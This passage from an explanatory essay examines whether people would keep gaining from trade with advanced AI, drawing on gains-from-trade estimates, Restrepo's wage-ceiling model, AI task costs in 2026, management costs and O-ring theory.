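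Bernhofen and Brown made the same calculation for all of Japan. They took the country's imports and exports between 1868 and 1875, scaled them down to allow for growth, and valued them at Japanese prices of 1851–53. At those prices, the imports would have cost about 0.22 gold ryō (the currency of the time) more per person than the exports would have brought in. That was between 5.4 and 9.1 per cent of income, depending on how they estimated GDP. The calculation is exact if opportunity costs stay constant, as they do for the inspector, but it overstates the gain if those costs rise as a country specialises.

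Nearly two-thirds of the 0.22 ryō came from woollens and muskets. Japan made no woollens and had fallen two centuries behind in weapons, so the old prices of these goods had to come from the small amount of Dutch and Chinese imports. The estimate is therefore least reliable for the goods that account for most of the gain. A large gain from these goods makes economic sense, because trade is worth most when it supplies something a country can hardly make for itself.

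An older estimate put Japan's gain as high as 65 per cent of income. Bernhofen and Brown reject it, partly because it included the benefits of imported Western technology. They suspect that such long-run effects, which are distinct from the gains from comparative advantage, are much larger.

In the reverse case, the US Congress banned almost all overseas trade from December 1807 to March 1809 to try to make Britain stop seizing American ships. According to *The Welfare Cost of Autarky* (Irwin, 2005), American export prices fell by about 27 per cent at home and import prices rose by about a third. Irwin valued the trade of 1807 at embargo prices, which gave a loss of $47 million. He then subtracted about $14 million, mainly for customs revenue on goods that still arrived and for the switch to other goods, including home-made ones. The remaining $33 million was about 5 per cent of national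 income, at a time when exports and shipping earned 13 per cent.

Irwin's range is 4.2 to 5.5 per cent, but the uncertainty is probably wider, since Irwin estimated 8 per cent in a 2001 draft. The figure also leaves out part of the country's gain from trade, because trade was already restricted before the embargo and did not stop completely during it.

For countries today, economists have to rely on models. *New Trade Models, Same Old Gains?* (Arkolakis, Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare, 2012) proved that in a large family of these models, the gain from trade can be calculated from only two numbers. One is *s*, the share of a country's spending that goes on its own products. The other is *e*, the trade elasticity, which measures how strongly buyers turn from imports to home products when trading becomes more expensive. The gain, as a share of income, is 1 − *s*^(1/*e*).

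In 2000, Americans spent 93 per cent of their money on American products, and most estimates of *e* lay between 5 and 10. With these values, the formula gives a gain of only 0.7 to 1.4 per cent. Costinot and Rodríguez-Clare reviewed a wider set of estimates in *The US Gains from Trade* (2018) and found a range of 2 to 8 per cent of GDP. They explain that a country gains little if it imports little or if its imports are close substitutes for what it could get at home.

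*Dynamic Models, New Gains from Trade?* (Boehm, Levchenko and colleagues, 2024), a working paper revised in February 2026, gives much larger numbers. It models firms that take years to enter and leave foreign markets. The formula depends on how trade responds to costs such as transport, but economists can usually observe only how it responds to tariffs. In these models, the two responses differ by more than economists had assumed, and imports are harder to replace. With the paper's preferred figure for the response to tariffs, the 2012 formula puts the American gain at 10.5 per cent, and the paper's own formula puts it at 28.3 per cent.

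Estimates for a single country with excellent statistics thus run from under 1 per cent to 28 per cent, and much of the difference comes from assumptions about how easily the country could replace what it buys. How much the owners of AI would gain from human work likewise depends on how easily they could replace it. If they spent 0.1 per cent of their budget on it and *e* were 5, their gain under the 2012 formula would be 0.02 per cent. AI that can do everything people do would be a very close substitute for them, which would make *e* higher and the gain even smaller. People would be more like a small country that imports most of what it uses, and such countries can gain a great deal.

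### Why people can gain as a group while workers lose

Like the English landlords who feared cheap imported food, workers can lose from trade while the group they belong to gains.

Samuelson and Wolfgang Stolper showed in 1941 how this happens. Their theorem concerns an economy that makes two products from two inputs, such as labour and land. If the price of the product that needs relatively more labour falls, wages fall by a larger percentage than the price. Workers are then worse off whichever product they buy, while landowners are better off.

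Here is an example with invented numbers. An economy has 300 hours of labour and 300 units of land. A report takes 2 hours of labour and 1 unit of land, and a batch of electricity takes 1 hour and 2 units. The economy makes 100 of each. Each sells for $3, which just covers its cost when an hour of labour and a unit of land each earn $1. Workers receive $300 in total, and so do landowners, enough for each group to buy 50 reports and 50 batches of electricity.

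AI companies then offer reports at $2.40 and buy electricity at $3. For local producers to cover their costs at those prices, the wage has to fall to $0.60 and the rent on land has to rise to $1.20:

- a report costs 2 × $0.60 + 1 × $1.20 = $2.40
- a batch of electricity costs 1 × $0.60 + 2 × $1.20 = $3

Total income is now $540, which is what the old 100 reports and 100 batches of electricity cost at the new prices. The group as a whole can still buy everything it bought before, and it gains if it exports some electricity in exchange for cheap reports. But the workers now receive only $180, and their old half of the goods would cost $270, so they can afford two-thirds of it. The landowners receive $360 and can afford a third more than before.

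Whether wages rise or fall depends on what the economy sells. If AI companies wanted to buy something that takes a lot of human labour, its price would rise, and wages would rise by even more. The theorem implies that workers would lose only if AI made labour-intensive products cheaper, as it would if it took over most kinds of work.

Bernhofen and Brown cite research by Osamu Saito which suggests that the real wages of urban day labourers in Japan halved while the country as a whole gained from trade. But Bernhofen and Brown (2017) report in *Gains from trade* that Japan was exporting its plentiful labour and importing scarce land, both in the form of goods. By Stolper and Samuelson's reasoning, wages should have risen, so something else must have pushed them down, perhaps the rapid inflation of those years.

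Samuelson thought a similar process had held back American wages. For a long time, almost no one but American workers could use the country's superior machinery and know-how. When these spread abroad after the Second World War, foreign workers competed with Americans much as if they had immigrated in large numbers. AI that can do human work would also add competitors, and could do so faster than any country's population has ever grown.

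The traditional reply is that the winners gain enough to compensate the losers. In the example, the landowners could hand over $90, and everyone could then buy at least what they had before. Samuelson did not think anyone had to accept this reply without evidence that the winners had paid or would pay.

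## What it would cost to replace a person with compute

Unlike the example of the inspector, a whole economy needs thousands of kinds of work, and its stock of compute can grow for decades while its population hardly grows. In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo works out what people would earn in such an economy once AGI can do everything they do. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest reading Restrepo's paper as a formal version of the claim that AGI would go on trading with people because its time has an opportunity cost. Restrepo's model supports that claim, but it also puts a ceiling on what people can earn.

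### People and compute in one model

In Restrepo's model, either people or compute can do any kind of work, and their contributions add up:

amount of work done = hours of human work + compute used ÷ *α*

Here *α* (alpha) is the compute needed to do as much of that work as a person does in an hour. It is 14.4 seconds of the AI system's time for the inspector's work and 3.6 seconds for analyses.

Restrepo assumes that AGI arrives, which in the model means that *α* is finite for every kind of work, including physical work, which AI does by controlling machines, and interpersonal work such as therapy. AI can then do any job with enough compute, though the amount needed may be too large to be worthwhile. He also assumes that compute keeps growing without limit, and that doubling the amount of every kind of work doubles output.

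He then divides work into two kinds. Work is a bottleneck if indefinite economic growth requires either that people or machines do ever more of it, or that an extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. His candidates include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, science, deliveries and national security. Work is supplementary if the economy can grow indefinitely with a fixed amount of it while its price stays bounded. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality, design, customer support, the work of judges and perhaps that of academic economists.

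### Why AI takes on all the bottleneck work

As compute grows, it stops making sense for AI to leave some kinds of work entirely to people, even work in which people have a comparative advantage. Suppose customers want inspections and analyses only in pairs, and that 100 people can each do two inspections an hour. If people do all the inspections and AI systems do all the analyses, customers get 200 pairs an hour, and adding more AI systems doesn't change that. Customers get more pairs if AI systems do inspections as well.

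| AI systems | Pairs an hour if both sides specialise | Pairs an hour if AI does both jobs | Pairs that the people add | The people's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 467 | 133 | 28.6% |
| 10 | 200 | 3,467 | 133 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 200 | 33,467 | 133 | 0.4% |

Restrepo's proof generalises this. Suppose AI leaves some bottleneck work entirely to people. The number of people is limited, so the amount of that work cannot keep growing, and one more unit of it must become ever more valuable. Eventually that unit is worth more than the compute AI would need to do it, and the owners of compute do better by using AI for it. Restrepo adds that Ricardo's theorem never required both sides to specialise, since a large enough partner makes both goods.

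The people in the example still specialise. All 100 carry out inspections because an hour of inspecting saves 14.4 seconds of AI time, while an hour of making analyses saves only 3.6 seconds.

### The ceiling on wages

Once AI does some of every kind of bottleneck work, output becomes a sum. An AI system needs 10.8 seconds to make a pair, so it makes about 333 in an hour. The 100 people save 1,440 seconds of AI time between them, which is 0.4 of an hour. Therefore:

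pairs an hour = 333 × (number of AI systems + 0.4)

If all work is bottleneck work, Restrepo's formula for the whole economy has the same form:

output = *A* × (compute + human work measured in compute)

*A* is the output that one more unit of compute adds. He measures each person's work by how much compute it saves in the job where she saves the most. Before AGI, machines usually make workers more productive, so more machines mean higher wages. In this formula, however, more compute does not change the value of an hour of human work.

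The inspector's wage therefore cannot exceed her replacement cost, which is the price of 14.4 seconds of AI time. If employers compete for her, her wage will equal that cost. In the example, she earns 1.33 pairs an hour. She would make only 0.67 pairs an hour working alone, so trade doubles her income. Her income would still only double if there were a million AI systems.

People who do supplementary work earn less than their replacement cost, because the owners of compute would automate their jobs if wages rose above it. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's argument that most human work will never be automated because it isn't important enough. In the paper, Restrepo calls this only an "intriguing possibility". Such jobs would survive because they pay too little to be worth automating, so this would not be especially good news for wages.

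Wages therefore stay above zero but no longer grow with the economy, and their share of income shrinks towards zero. Restrepo's title refers to this. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped working today. In the example with a hundred AI systems, output would fall by 0.4 per cent if all the people stopped working.

His extension of the model softens the result somewhat. If AI also does scientific research, better technology raises the output of every unit of compute and every hour of human work. The ceiling on wages then rises in real terms, but output rises faster because compute is growing too. For example, if compute and technology each grow by 10 per cent a year, wages rise by about 10 per cent a year and output by about 20.

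How wages reach the ceiling depends on what limits AI. If compute is scarce, AI takes over tasks gradually and wages don't jump suddenly. If compute is plentiful but an algorithm is missing, people with a skill that AI still lacks can earn far more than the ceiling until someone finds the algorithm, and then their wages drop at once. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) similarly predicts that pay for work with measurable results will fall towards the cost of compute, while pay for other work will rise with productivity until somebody finds a way to measure its results too.

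### How much compute is a person worth?

Restrepo compares the capacity of the world's computers with that of human brains. Estimates for one brain run from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, so the brains of eight billion people perform between 8 × 10²⁴ and 8 × 10²⁷. He puts the capacity of all computers at about 10²¹. That figure comes from a 2023 estimate and is surely too low by now, but even a hundred times as much would be only an eightieth of the lowest total for people. On these numbers, computers have far too little capacity to replace all human work at present, and the ceiling that replacement cost sets on wages is very high.

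The cost of replacing a person with compute would not stay high relative to the economy if compute kept growing. If the world's computing capacity reached 10³⁰ operations a second, all people together would be equivalent to between 0.0008 and 0.8 per cent of it. Restrepo cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10⁵⁴, which would make the human share negligible.

Getting to 10³⁰ could take decades. Capacity grew a thousandfold between 1980 and 2007, and at that pace a billionfold increase would take about 80 years. If capacity doubled every year, it would take 30. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), replying to Restrepo in *Discussion*, warn that growth may slow. They report that the computing power a dollar buys in microprocessors grew by 48 per cent a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8 per cent a year from 2008 to 2013. They also cite a study of tasks that computer vision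 could already do, which estimated that people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

But the brain figures probably overstate how much compute is needed to replace a person. A worker's wage depends on the compute needed to do the job, and a computer doesn't have to do it the way a brain does. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, point out that a calculation that takes a computer one operation probably takes a brain the equivalent of billions. The total for eight billion people also includes children and counts every hour of the day, even when people are asleep.

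*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) estimates that a language model like GPT-4 needs 10¹¹ to 10¹³ operations for reasoning tasks. If that is roughly the rate per second, matching the reasoning of eight billion people would take between 8 × 10²⁰ and 8 × 10²² operations per second, and the lower figure is already within Restrepo's estimate of present capacity. Better algorithms keep reducing the compute a task needs. According to Thompson and colleagues, algorithms developed between 2014 and 2023 improved language models as much as 22,000 times more compute would have.

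Physical work may be different. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that seeing, moving and handling things are easy for people but take computers an enormous amount of calculation, while logic and mathematics are the reverse. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* argues that physical bottleneck work could therefore stay with people for a long time, and keep labour's share of income above zero for as long as it did. People would also move into that work, because Restrepo's ceiling depends on whichever job within a person's abilities would take the most compute to do. An accountant who could retrain as a plumber, for example, would have the plumber's ceiling.

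### Do tasks have a maximum complexity?

Restrepo's conclusions depend on his assumption that AI can do every kind of work with some finite amount of compute. Korinek and Suh examine what happens to wages with and without such a limit. They divide all work into very small tasks and rank them by the compute each requires. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises exponentially. If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it; otherwise, some work always remains for people.

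They simulated four scenarios:

- In "business as usual", tasks have no maximum complexity and machines take over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year. Output grows by about 2 per cent a year, and wages rise more or less in step.
- In the baseline AGI scenario, tasks have a maximum complexity and machines reach it after 20 years. Wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. Growth settles at 18 per cent a year.
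- If machines need only 5 years, wages collapse after about 3.
- In the last scenario, machines take over many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains. Wages collapse, then begin to recover around the ninth year, when investment has caught up.

Wages can collapse even while some tasks still require people, because workers displaced from other tasks compete for the work that remains. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, with ten units of capital for each unit of labour, wages start to fall when machines can do about 83 per cent of tasks, and they lose about 85 per cent of their value. Once machines can do 91 per cent, an hour of labour earns no more than the capital that could replace it. So people could be irreplaceable at 9 per cent of tasks and still earn no more than Restrepo's ceiling.

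Even if tasks can be endlessly complex, wages stay good only if machines take them over slowly enough for investment to keep up. And if production needs a resource that nobody can make more of, such as certain minerals, labour eventually stops being scarce even in the "business as usual" scenario. In the simulation where such a resource receives a tenth of income, wages peak after about ten years. Thompson and colleagues make the same objection to Restrepo's model, which leaves out rare earths and other materials that neither people nor compute can replace.

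It seems safer to assume that there is a limit to what people can do, since the brain is finite, an argument Korinek and Suh also mention. But there may be no such limit on the work that people choose to keep for themselves.

### Work that people value because a person does it

Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes. Spectators care about human struggle and achievement, so it is hard to say how much compute would replace a footballer. Korinek and Suh use the term "nostalgic jobs" for jobs that society may reserve for people even after machines can do them as well or better, such as priest, judge and lawmaker.

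Restrepo argues that for most social work, enough compute can make up for the missing human touch. He imagines an AI system that matches the best therapists in the world, knows the patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. He doubts that many patients would insist on a human therapist, or that parents would keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. In his model, the human touch only raises *α*, the amount of compute needed to replace a person.

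That answer does not work for sport, where audiences pay to see people perform. In the slides for a talk, also called *We Wont Be Missed*, Restrepo accepts that all the value of arts and sports may come from watching people perform. But human performers still have to compete with AI-made entertainment, and he finds it hard to think of anything valued for cultural reasons as a bottleneck, because tastes differ too much between cultures. His example is Tom Brady, the American football star, who would have been poor in Colombia. Restrepo argues that even if everyone valued some human art infinitely, it would support rising wages only "for a select few".

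But even a fairly weak preference for human work could break Restrepo's ceiling. Suppose people spend 1 per cent of their income on things that only a human can provide, however rich they become. In an economy a thousand times the size of today's, that would be ten times today's entire output, and it would all go to human workers. Their work would be a bottleneck by Restrepo's own definition, because its value would rise without limit and no amount of compute could do it. His point about a select few is convincing for performers whom millions can watch at once, but much less so for nurses, teachers and waiters, who can look after only a few people at a time.

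The question is whether rich people, including the owners of compute, will keep spending a steady share of their income on services provided by other people. Thompson and colleagues note that consumers shift towards health care, entertainment and education as they get richer, although AI can supply much of that as well. Korinek and Suh suspect that some preferences for human workers will weaken. It may be hard to defend human judges once AI judges are clearly fairer, and a robot priest might be impossible to tell from a human one. A government could also reserve work for people by law. In Korinek and Suh's simulation of this policy, wages keep growing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output it could have had.

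### What an hour of work costs in 2026

*TreasuryQA Bench* (October 2026) tests AI models on answering questions from an archive of scanned financial records. An attempt at one question cost an average of $0.62 with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, $1.56 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and $2.45 with Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

If a clerk needs half an hour to answer such a question, AI can attempt an hour's worth of her work for $1.24, $3.12 or $4.90, depending on the model. The half hour is a guess. If she needed only ten minutes, the range would be $3.72 to $14.70, and if she needed two hours, it would be $0.31 to $1.23. These are prices for attempts, some of which fail. If half the answers were wrong and the employer could tell which, each right answer would cost twice as much. On most of these assumptions, the clerk's ceiling for this task is still below what clerks earn in any rich country.

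Work near the limit of what a model can do costs far more. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, the philosopher Toby Ord looked at software tasks that the research organisation METR had timed with human engineers. GPT-5, released in 2025, cost about $13 for each hour of human work on tasks that take a person 45 minutes, but about $120 an hour on tasks that take two hours. An older OpenAI model, o3, cost $350 an hour on the longest tasks it could manage, more than a human engineer costs, and failed half of them. The ceiling on a programmer's pay can therefore be a few dollars an hour for one part of her job and above her present wage for another.

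How fast these prices are falling depends on how they are measured. AI companies charge by the token, and *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) calculates how the price of a token changed between January 2025 and July 2026. It finds that each model's own price fell by only about 7 per cent a year, but that the price for a constant level of capability fell by about 40 per cent a year, because companies kept releasing better models at similar prices. That second fall came entirely in 2025, and the paper finds none from January to July 2026. Nvidia has since reported a steep fall, but its figures mostly cover later months.

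Prices fall much faster in studies that follow the cheapest model able to reach a given test score. Zhu cites one that found prices falling each year to between a fifth and a tenth of the previous year's level. He cites another, by Emberson and Roodman, that found the cost of completing a task falling to about a thirteenth each year since 2023. Zhu's own figures for completed tasks do not establish any fall, but he cannot test Emberson and Roodman's result because he had token counts for only 14 of the 87 models on the cost frontier in their data, all from a single point in 2026.

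Models with the same prices per token can cost different amounts per task because they can use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon have the same list prices for ordinary input and for output, yet in *TreasuryQA Bench* an attempt with Argon cost four times as much. Argon wrote almost six times as many tokens. It also took in about 900,000 tokens of input at full price, compared with about 4,000 for Sol, which got nearly all of its input at a lower price from a cache of text it had already processed.

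Such stores matter because an agent works in many steps and repeatedly sends the same material to the model, as *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) explains. In the coding tasks that *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) examined, repeated input made up at least 90 per cent of the tokens. The model's output made up about 3 per cent of the tokens but half or more of the bill. A fall in the price of one kind of token may therefore reduce the price of the task only slightly.

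Employers can also choose to spend more. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) reports that one data-analysis task cost $8.46 with GPT-6 Astra and 5.5 cents with GLM. Dividing the work among several agents multiplied the cost by between 1.7 and 4, depending on the group of models. List prices also vary widely within one company. According to *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI charged $60 for a million output tokens from its old model o1, $8 for o3, $30 for GPT-5.5 and $1.20 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Prices therefore appear to have fallen by 98 per cent if o1 is compared with Luna, but to have almost quadrupled if o3 is compared with GPT-5.5.

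In the clerk's case, $4.90 becomes 38 cents in five years if the cost of a task falls by 40 per cent a year, or in one year if it falls as fast as Emberson and Roodman found.

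## Subtracting the cost of managing people

The example so far assumes that the inspector needs no instructions, makes no mistakes and works for free. A real employer has to find her, explain the job, wait for the results, check and correct them, pay her, and answer for the damage if she misses a fault. These make up the management cost, and the net gain is the gross gain minus this cost. An hour of her work brings a gross gain of only 3 analyses, which the AI system makes in less than 11 seconds, so even a small management cost can make the trade not worthwhile.

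### What it costs to use someone else's work

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase argued that firms exist because using a market is costly. A buyer has to find out who sells what and at what price, and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. A firm avoids many of these contracts by hiring people and telling them what to do, but directing them is also costly, and becomes more so as the firm grows. An AI company that wants human inspections would likewise have contracting costs if it bought them one by one and management costs if it hired an inspector.

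Finding a person, checking her qualifications and training her are one-off costs. Instructions, questions, checks, corrections and payments recur as she works, as does the risk of having to pay for her mistakes. The economist Walter Oi (1983), in *The Fixed Employment Costs of Specialized Labor*, calls labour "quasi-fixed" because an employer pays both a wage that varies with the work done and a fixed cost to recruit and train each worker. Oi traces the idea to J. M. Clark, who wrote in 1923 that specialised training is a kind of fixed capital, because nobody can withdraw the investment and use it in another line of business.

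### How much attention the gain can pay for

The AI system makes an analysis every 3.6 seconds, so the gross gain of 3 analyses for each hour the inspector works equals 10.8 seconds of the system's time. For any gain to remain, the system has to give her instructions, answer her questions and check two inspections in less time than that. It can't check the inspections by repeating them, since that would take 14.4 seconds.

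| AI time spent on her per hour of her work | Management cost, in analyses | Net gain | Net gain if the AI system makes both products ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.08 seconds | 0.3 | 2.7 | 0 |
| 5 seconds | 1.39 | 1.61 | −10.89 |
| 10.8 seconds | 3 | 0 | −27 |
| 15 seconds | 4.17 | −1.17 | −38.67 |

A company that is free to decline will not accept the losses in this table. If it expects to spend 15 seconds an hour managing her, it does not trade with her and has its AI system do the inspections, so the realised gain is zero. The gain can be negative only if the company is forced to trade, for example by a law requiring a human inspector, or if she takes more time to manage than it expected, for example because she asks more questions. Such a law could be worth having for other reasons, such as safety, but it would not produce a gain from trade.

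Even when the trade is still worthwhile, the need to manage the inspector may reduce her earnings rather than the company's. When inspectors are scarce and companies compete for them, she would receive 4 analyses an hour if managing her took no attention. If she needs 5 seconds of attention, no company will offer her more than 2.61. That is still much more than the 1 analysis she could make alone.

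The last column of the table shows what happens if the AI system becomes ten times faster at both products while managing her takes as long as before. The gross gain is still 3 analyses, but the system now makes an analysis in 0.36 seconds, so the break-even point falls to 1.08 seconds. If managing her also becomes ten times faster, the 5 seconds of attention become 0.5 seconds and the net gain stays at 1.61 analyses. Faster AI therefore threatens her job only to the extent that managing her speeds up less than production does. An AI system reads her report, so that part of managing her should speed up too.

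Costs that the company pays in money are less likely to fall as fast as the gain from her work. When analyses sell for $1 each, the gross gain from an hour of her work is $3. After owners have added enough compute to bring the price down to 5 cents, the gain is 15 cents. The cost of the system's attention falls at the same rate, but an insurance premium or a bank fee doesn't. If insuring her costs 20 cents an hour, the trade ends however little attention she needs.

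### How long one-off costs take to recover

Suppose that finding, vetting and training an inspector takes half an hour of AI time, in which the AI could have done 500 analyses. If the company and the inspector together gain 3 analyses for each hour she works, they need 167 hours to make up for the lost analyses, or about four weeks of full-time work. If she also needs 5 seconds of the AI's attention each hour, they need about 310 hours, or nearly eight weeks.

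Oi's theory turns this into a rule for hiring. In equilibrium, the value that an extra worker adds in each period equals her expected wage plus a share of the fixed cost, *q*:

*q* = *F* ÷ (the sum of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* over the periods she is expected to stay)

*F* is the fixed cost, *r* the interest rate and *t* the period number. Without interest, *q* is *F* divided by the hours she stays. An hour of the inspector's work saves the company 4 analyses. If she stays for 1,000 hours, *q* is half an analysis, and the company can pay her up to 3.5 analyses an hour, or 2.11 if she needs 5 seconds of attention an hour. If she stays for only 250 hours, *q* is 2 analyses. The company could pay her at most 0.61 an hour after allowing for the attention, so she would do better on her own.

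The rule changes once she has been trained, because the fixed cost is sunk. Oi concludes that a firm keeps a worker as long as she adds more than her wage. Say the AI system improves from 500 inspections an hour to 800. Her two inspections now save 2.5 analyses instead of 4, or 1.11 after subtracting the 5 seconds of attention. This is slightly more than the 1 analysis she could make alone, so she and the company can both gain a little if she stays. But a new inspector would need 4,500 hours, more than two years of full-time work, to recover the cost of training. The company would therefore keep its existing inspectors and stop hiring, and human employment would shrink as people left.

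Employers seem to respond to fixed costs as Oi's theory predicts. *An Examination of Firms' Employment Costs* used American data from 1982 on what firms spent on searching, hiring, training and firing. Firms with higher costs had lower turnover, fewer vacancies and longer hours per worker.

One-off costs matter more if jobs change quickly. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, Steve Newman objects that even where people could find work, the jobs might change too fast for them to keep up. In the example, a job that changed every month would barely last long enough to pay for the training, even if the inspector needed no attention. According to Uneasy Money's *Walter Oi and the Productivity Puzzle* (2016), productivity already grows more slowly when many workers are new to the labour force or changing jobs, especially when they are changing occupations. This is less of a problem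 for simple work that many firms do in the same way because, as Oi notes, new workers need little orientation.

### When explaining takes longer than doing

Newman also objects that an AI system could finish many jobs in less time than it would take to explain them to a person. By that test, the company should stop hiring the inspector when managing her takes 14.4 seconds, the time its system would need to do her two inspections. But the gain disappears sooner, at 10.8 seconds, because she also gives up an analysis that she could have made for herself.

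A reader of Newman's blog, Second Thoughts, replied that such overhead won't matter because AI time will be too expensive. The reader expected AI systems to be busy with fusion, quantum computing and curing disease, and their owners to want an enormous payment to divert them to anything a person can do. But managing people takes up the same expensive time, so the reply works only if something cheaper does the managing. If an hour of AI time becomes twice as valuable, the 14.4 seconds that the inspector saves are worth twice as much, but so is every second that the system spends on her. The break-even point rises from 10.8 seconds to 12.6, and it can never rise above 14.4 however valuable AI time becomes.

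In another objection, Newman says he expects AI generally to make better products than people from the same inputs. He doubts, for example, that anyone will have a person drive a delivery van once AI drives more safely. People may also tie up equipment for longer. Suppose an inspection requires a test bench, and the inspector occupies it for an hour to do what the AI system does in 14.4 seconds. If an hour's rent on the bench is more than the price of about 3 analyses, the extra rent uses up the whole gain. At 5 cents an analysis, that limit is about 15 cents an hour, which would barely cover the rent on a desk.

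Newman also expects human work to be of lower quality. The same reader replied that it will be much cheaper too, which is a good answer for some work. If customers value a human inspection at 80 per cent of an AI inspection, the gross gain falls from 3 analyses to 2.2, so there is still a reason to trade. A lower price helps less if a bad inspection ruins something else.

### Mistakes that spoil other work

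The space shuttle *Challenger* exploded because one minor part, a rubber seal called an O-ring, failed in the cold. The economist Michael Kremer modelled production in which a mistake in any of several tasks can spoil the result in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993). Collins explains in *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development* that a worker's skill in this model is the probability that she performs her task properly. In the simplest version, every task must succeed, so the expected value of the product is its full value multiplied by each worker's probability of success.

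If a product takes ten steps, all of which must succeed, and AI systems perform each step with a 99 per cent success rate, the product succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. If a person with a 90 per cent success rate takes over one step, the product succeeds about 82 per cent of the time, and its expected value falls by about 9 per cent. Even if she worked for free, the company would save only the cost of having an AI system do that step.

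The inspector's mistakes could easily destroy more than her work gains. Suppose that in 1 inspection out of 100 she misses a fault that the AI system would have caught, and that each missed fault spoils work worth 150 analyses. At two inspections an hour, she spoils an average of 3 analyses' worth of work an hour, which is the entire gross gain. The AI system produces 150 analyses in nine minutes. If it becomes ten times faster and nine minutes of its work still depend on each inspection, a missed fault spoils 1,500 analyses' worth of work, and missing a fault in 1 inspection out of 1,000 is enough to cancel the gain.

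In Kremer's model, workers who make few mistakes end up working with each other, because a careful worker is worth most where the rest of the work is also sound. By the same reasoning, AI systems that make fewer mistakes than people would work with each other on long and valuable chains of tasks, while people would work with other people or on jobs where a mistake does little harm. Kremer found that wages rise steeply with skill in this model, so a fairly small difference in reliability could mean a large difference in pay.

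The encyclopedia article *O-Ring Theory* points out that the model assumes several low-skill workers cannot replace one high-skill worker. That is too strict for some work, such as inspection, where three people could check the same item independently and go by the majority. If each is wrong 5 per cent of the time, the majority is wrong only 0.7 per cent of the time. But three hours of work would produce only two finished inspections, and the gross gain would fall from 3 analyses per human hour to a third of an analysis. The AI system could then spend no more than 1.2 seconds an hour managing each person.

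### Why people don't trade with ants

People who expect advanced AI to have no use for humanity sometimes say that "we don't trade with ants", usually meaning that ants have nothing worth buying. Katja Grace (2023) disagrees, arguing that people don't trade with ants because the two can't communicate.

She estimates what a colony of a million ants could earn. It eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, which would cost about $3 in sugar, and she allows $5 to tempt the ants away from foraging. Based on how quickly meat ants strip a carcass, she estimates that the colony could clear about 70 grams of crumbs a day, more than she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. A human cleaner charges about $35 an hour. Ants would be even more useful inside pipes or on the outside of tall buildings, where people can hardly reach.

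Trade with ants would therefore bring a gross gain, but nobody can collect it, because people cannot tell ants what they want or that they will give something in return, and an ant may not have the memory to keep a promise it made five minutes ago. AI systems can talk to people, so Grace concludes that this obstacle won't apply to them. She accepts that people may have less to offer AI than ants have to offer people, since ants can do many things that people can't, while AI may eventually be able to do everything that people do.

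Grace is right about the ants, but her argument shows only that communicating with people would not take prohibitively long. The inspector is worth hiring only if communication takes less than 10.8 seconds an hour. Grace also points out that two parties can gain from trade with very few shared concepts, which may be more useful here. If people could tell ants just one thing, that leaving the house would earn them a plate of honey in the garden, both sides would benefit. People's trade with AI would probably last longest in work where the instructions are as short and the result is as easy to check.

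### Coordination as a skill

The inspector uses managers' time but doesn't manage anyone. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) examines what happens to professional managers as AI improves. Its model distinguishes competence, meaning skill at particular tasks, from coordination, meaning the ability to work well with others. A good coordinator understands shared norms, communicates efficiently and doesn't pursue private aims at the team's expense. Greater competence raises output per worker by the same proportion in firms of every size. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before its members get in each other's way.

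In their example there are 14 people. Six coders score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and six writers score the reverse. All twelve score 0.75 at coordination. Two coordinators score only 1 at both tasks but 0.97 at coordination. A firm needs both coding and writing, and its weaker skill holds it back. The size at which it produces most per worker is:

best size = 1.75 ÷ (1 − average coordination) − 1

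For a firm of coders and writers, this gives 6 people, three of each, who together make about 83 units of output. Adding a coordinator as a seventh member raises output to 91. She would come last in any test of individual ability and would earn 0.70 working alone, but she earns 2.41 in the firm.

The model then adds AI systems that firms can copy as often as they like. Wages are measured in multiples of the cost of running one copy, and a person who doesn't work has an outside option worth 0.25.

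| Stage of AI | Wage of coders and writers | Wage of coordinators |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4.15 | 2.41 |
| AI matches the average person at tasks and coordination | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| AI is better than anyone at both tasks but coordinates no better than before | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Everyone still has a job in all three cases, but wages fall because AI, unlike people, can be copied. The coordinators earn more than the specialists only in the last case. There, they work alongside AI systems, whose growing output makes good coordination more valuable, while the specialists form their own teams and serve a smaller market.

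The coordinators lose this position when AI learns to coordinate. Imas and colleagues call AI "supercooperative" if its coordination score exceeds 1. Above that score, a firm of AI systems produces more per copy as it grows, so one giant firm can supply a very large market. If AI becomes supercooperative while its task skills stay modest, some coordinators lose their jobs but all the specialists keep theirs. If AI also becomes better than everyone at the tasks, the coordinators are out of work, while the specialists still work in the smaller market. Imas and colleagues say the specialists keep working because of comparative advantage, but they limit this claim to AI that has only just become superintelligent.

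The coordinators kept their jobs because they had an absolute advantage: they coordinated better than the AI did. Newman made a similar distinction when another reader asked whether unusual cases would be enough to keep people occupied. He replied that it is legitimate to imagine AI that handles such cases badly, but that this is a different scenario from one in which AI is better at everything.

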